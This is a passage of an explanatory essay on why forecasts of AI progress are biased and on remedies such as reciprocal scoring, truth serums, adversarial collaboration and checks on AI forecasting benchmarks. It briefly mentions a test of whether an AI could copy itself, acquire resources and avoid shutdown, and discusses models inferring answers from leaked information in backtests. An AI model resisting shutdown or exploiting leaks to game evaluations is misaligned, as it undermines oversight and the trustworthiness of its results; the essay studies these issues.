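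Longer records would help, but few AI forecasters have them. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 separate questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one. Participants in the original Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, needed nine months to build such a record. The AI Forecast Ledger had settled only five public claims, from several people, by September 2026.

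When forecasts are weighted by forecasters' track records, forecasters have a reason to manage those records. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 will worsen it by giving any probability between 40 and 60 percent, whatever happens. Weighting by average score therefore penalises forecasters for admitting that they don't know. If the weights depend on beating other forecasters, someone can make their main account look better by opening extra accounts and making bad forecasts with them.

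### Questions that resolve late or never

Past accuracy is little help with questions about 2100, and paying forecasters for accuracy encourages them to understate the risk of human extinction, because they can't collect if it happens. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking an employee whether her firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promising to pay her for accuracy afterwards. She will collect nothing if the firm fails, so her best strategy is to say the risk is zero.

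Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome, which is not yet known. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two separate groups, asks each person to predict the other group's median answer, and gives larger prizes for closer predictions. The organiser can pay as soon as both groups have answered, so forecasters have no reason to favour events that might happen early, or to ignore disasters that would prevent payment.

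Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentive with an example in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer loses the prize. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, and expects careful work to lead each of them to the same answer, only the careful answer is stable.

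In the main test, 1,284 people recruited online were randomly assigned to three groups and given ten forecasting tasks. The first group earned rewards for accuracy. The second was told that they would earn most by predicting what superforecasters had said. The third had no reward for accuracy. Both of the first two groups did better than the third. The second was slightly less accurate than the first, but the difference could be due to chance.

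This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the participants were not predicting people like themselves. They probably assumed superforecasters would be close to the truth, which gave them a stronger reason to report their honest best guess. In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams gave similar answers, but this does not prove they were right, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy.

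Reciprocal scoring can also preserve a bias that both groups share. Suppose a forecaster expects transformative AI in 2045 but thinks the other group will say 2035, because its members have all read the same reports. Her best strategy is to write 2035, so her disagreement goes unrecorded. Karger and colleagues answer that organisers should choose people with good forecasting records, whom others will not suspect of bias. But superforecasters have such records and still underestimated how fast AI would progress.

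Private information creates a similar problem. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 percent. This works for facts that anyone might find, such as one in an obscure article, but an engineer who has seen an unreleased model knows that the other team almost certainly has not, so she would score best by ignoring what she saw. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores, which would at least show how the same people perform on questions with known answers.

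In Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict what share of other people will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 20 percent of AI researchers will say "AGI before 2030", and 30 percent actually do. Those who gave that answer score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, while those who gave the other answer score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

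The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately expects AGI before 2030 tends to think that view is more common than other people think it is. She therefore expects it to be more common than the group predicts, and gains by giving it as her answer. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same background beliefs, and the original version needs many respondents. People can also coordinate on false answers that are rewarded at least as well as honest ones.

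In most published tests of the truth serum, researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most but didn't explain the scoring. Lehmann argues that such studies show only that this statement works. The statement often does work. In one experiment, people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77 percent of their earnings, but people donated 44 percent when the money was real. When people were told that honesty paid before answering the hypothetical question, they said 47 percent.

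In another study, 81 percent of participants voted for a donation when it was hypothetical and 40 percent when it was real. The statement about honesty lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66 percent, and it affected only women and inexperienced participants, which is discouraging for panels of experienced AI researchers. The best evidence for the serum itself comes from an experiment in which participants heard no such statement but saw their scores after each answer, and claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the experiment went on.

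Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for getting people to report their beliefs truthfully and does not recommend using them yet, because the evidence is weak and most are too complicated for participants to understand. Even a method that worked perfectly would reveal only what people believe, so it would remove strategic misrepresentation but not motivated reasoning or selection bias.

### Putting opponents in the same room

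Argument might correct sincere biases, which remain even when forecasters report their beliefs honestly. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk in 2023 and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The participants were 11 people worried about AI, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters.

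The participants discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics' median rose slightly, from about 0.1 to 0.12 percent. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

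The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. This question also covered outcomes milder than extinction, such as very low well-being, so these figures are not directly comparable with the shorter-term ones. Even so, much of the disagreement seems to have been about how soon AI would become dangerous. The project involved 22 people and did not change anyone's career or funding, so it could not show whether incentives had caused the disagreement.

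### What organisations can do

An organisation can start a forecast from the record of similar projects, known as a reference class, instead of its staff's judgement. In the transport data, rail projects cost on average 45 percent more than estimated, so a planner who receives an estimate of $100 million would budget $145 million. This corrects for both optimism and lying, even if the planner doesn't know which occurred.

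The result depends on choosing the right reference class. Suppose a company forecasts that AI will do most of a junior accountant's work by 2029. The record on benchmark scores suggests that this date is too late, while the record of company leaders' promises about practical work suggests that it is too early. Anyone with a stake in the answer can choose whichever class suits them. Having an outsider choose the class before seeing the forecast would make this harder.

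When a forecaster discloses a financial stake, such as shares in an AI company, readers can tell which way the forecast may lean, but not whether to add two months or ten years to it. Disclosure works better when it includes something to compare, such as the dates the forecaster gave before acquiring the shares. Reputation is harder to disclose than shares, although a forecaster known for one date may have just as much reason to defend it.

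A public bet discourages exaggeration only if the stake is large enough. A founder with $100 million in shares who bets $10,000 on AGI by 2030 recovers the whole stake if the publicity raises the value of those shares by 0.01 percent. Bets can also reflect a person's circumstances instead of their beliefs. Someone who expects AI to take her job might bet on fast progress as insurance, since she would win the bet when she most needed the money. Hoga and Lehmann cite experiments in which people changed their stated probabilities when they could hedge in this way. In a bet on human extinction, the sceptic can pay first and get the money back with interest if humanity survives, but has to trust the other side to repay.

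Anonymous surveys remove the public reward for boldness or caution, unless respondents repeat forecasts they have already published. But anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking any one person's record. Permanent code numbers, like those in the Philadelphia Fed's survey of economists, would let outsiders score each respondent over time without revealing names.

Herbert Lin recommends several safeguards for large projects in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*. A programme's supporters should state in advance the period over which others will judge it, from the first spending to full operation. Its managers should have enough technical training to question optimistic assumptions. Independent reviewers, including "red teams" that look for faults in the plan, should start early and continue throughout. At preset decision points, officials should release more money only if tests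 confirm enough progress.

Lin offers these as recommendations and does not measure how well they work. A technical milestone may also fail to test a programme's main problem. The American airborne laser was meant to destroy missiles just after launch, but this would have required Boeing 747s to circle slowly inside enemy airspace. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, ended the programme for that reason, he said, and a successful laser test would not have removed the requirement.

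Under a stop-or-go rule, an AI company could decide in January to end a project unless its system completes 60 percent of a hidden set of accounting tasks by June. The rule limits how much the company loses if the forecast was optimistic, and no one has to prove why it was. The rule fails if the project's manager can choose easier tasks in May. Independent review has a similar weakness when the reviewer needs the company's permission. For example, Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's published report.

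### Whether AI forecasters avoid the problem

Institutional incentives can still bias an AI system's forecasts, because its developers have jobs and shares to lose even though the system does not. They choose its training data and decide which version to enter in a forecasting contest, and many of them sell the system. Its training data also includes forecasts by people with the usual incentives.

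*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how forecasting contests can reward developers for the wrong kind of system. If every question in a contest depends on who wins an election with even odds, a calibrated system gives 50 percent to everything and is certain of a Brier score of 0.25. Another system assumes that one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly. It has an equal chance of scoring 0, which is perfect, or 1, the worst possible score. The second system does worse on average but is more likely to come first, so a developer who wants to win the contest has reason to enter it.

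Testing a model on past events can also reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model by asking whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had already died. If the model can infer that the researcher knows the answer, it can therefore infer that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10 percent of the questions in one dataset were trivial for similar reasons. Search engines also leak information about later events. Even with results restricted to dates before 2020, a search for "jan 6" returned pages about American politics, an association that became strong only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

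ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids most of these leaks by asking about events that have not yet happened. In July 2026, the institute reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. Those questions often test judgement better than the benchmark's other questions, which come from sources such as economic and weather data and favour systems that can process many figures quickly.

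The claim of parity is based on finding no clear difference in accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15 percent. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference that the test was too small to detect. The institute acknowledges this uncertainty. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable each month.

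Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that even the 2024 comparison was unfair, because the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which did better than individuals in earlier randomised trials. *Not So Fast* also says that some supposed tests of judgement, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, are questions about data.

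Its most important objection is that AI systems may copy market prices. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A system that copies prices has not shown that it can forecast independently, and it also copies the human traders' biases. If impatience inflates a market's forecast, the system will repeat the inflated figure.

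Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute, so its examples need checking. It cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast American interest rates about as well as the market did, partly by relying on market prices. Superforecasters gave the September 2025 rate cut a 100 percent chance beforehand, while the market's figure was in the low 90s. But both forecasts had the cut as very likely, and one correct forecast is weak evidence that superforecasters reliably beat a market.

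AI systems also make systematic errors. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues tested six models on scientific advances that became public after the models' training data ended. All six tended to predict dates that were too late. The median error was 4 months for Meta's LLaMA 3.3, 6.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 13 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26 for the older GPT-4o.

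Part of this lateness comes from the choice of questions. The researchers asked for dates only for advances that had already happened, which left out those the models might have expected too early. A separate test asked whether particular advances would happen at all. The models were right 45 to 53 percent of the time, but answering "no" to every question would have been right 57 percent of the time. More information helped but did not solve the problem. Given the same evidence about 100 advances in AI, people answered 73 percent of these yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o 52.5 percent. Some of the people may have remembered the results, although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised.

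Newer models may do better, but a model can evidently be biased in one direction even without career incentives. If an organisation averages such models' forecasts with those of superforecasters, who also expected AI progress later than it came, the average will also be too late.
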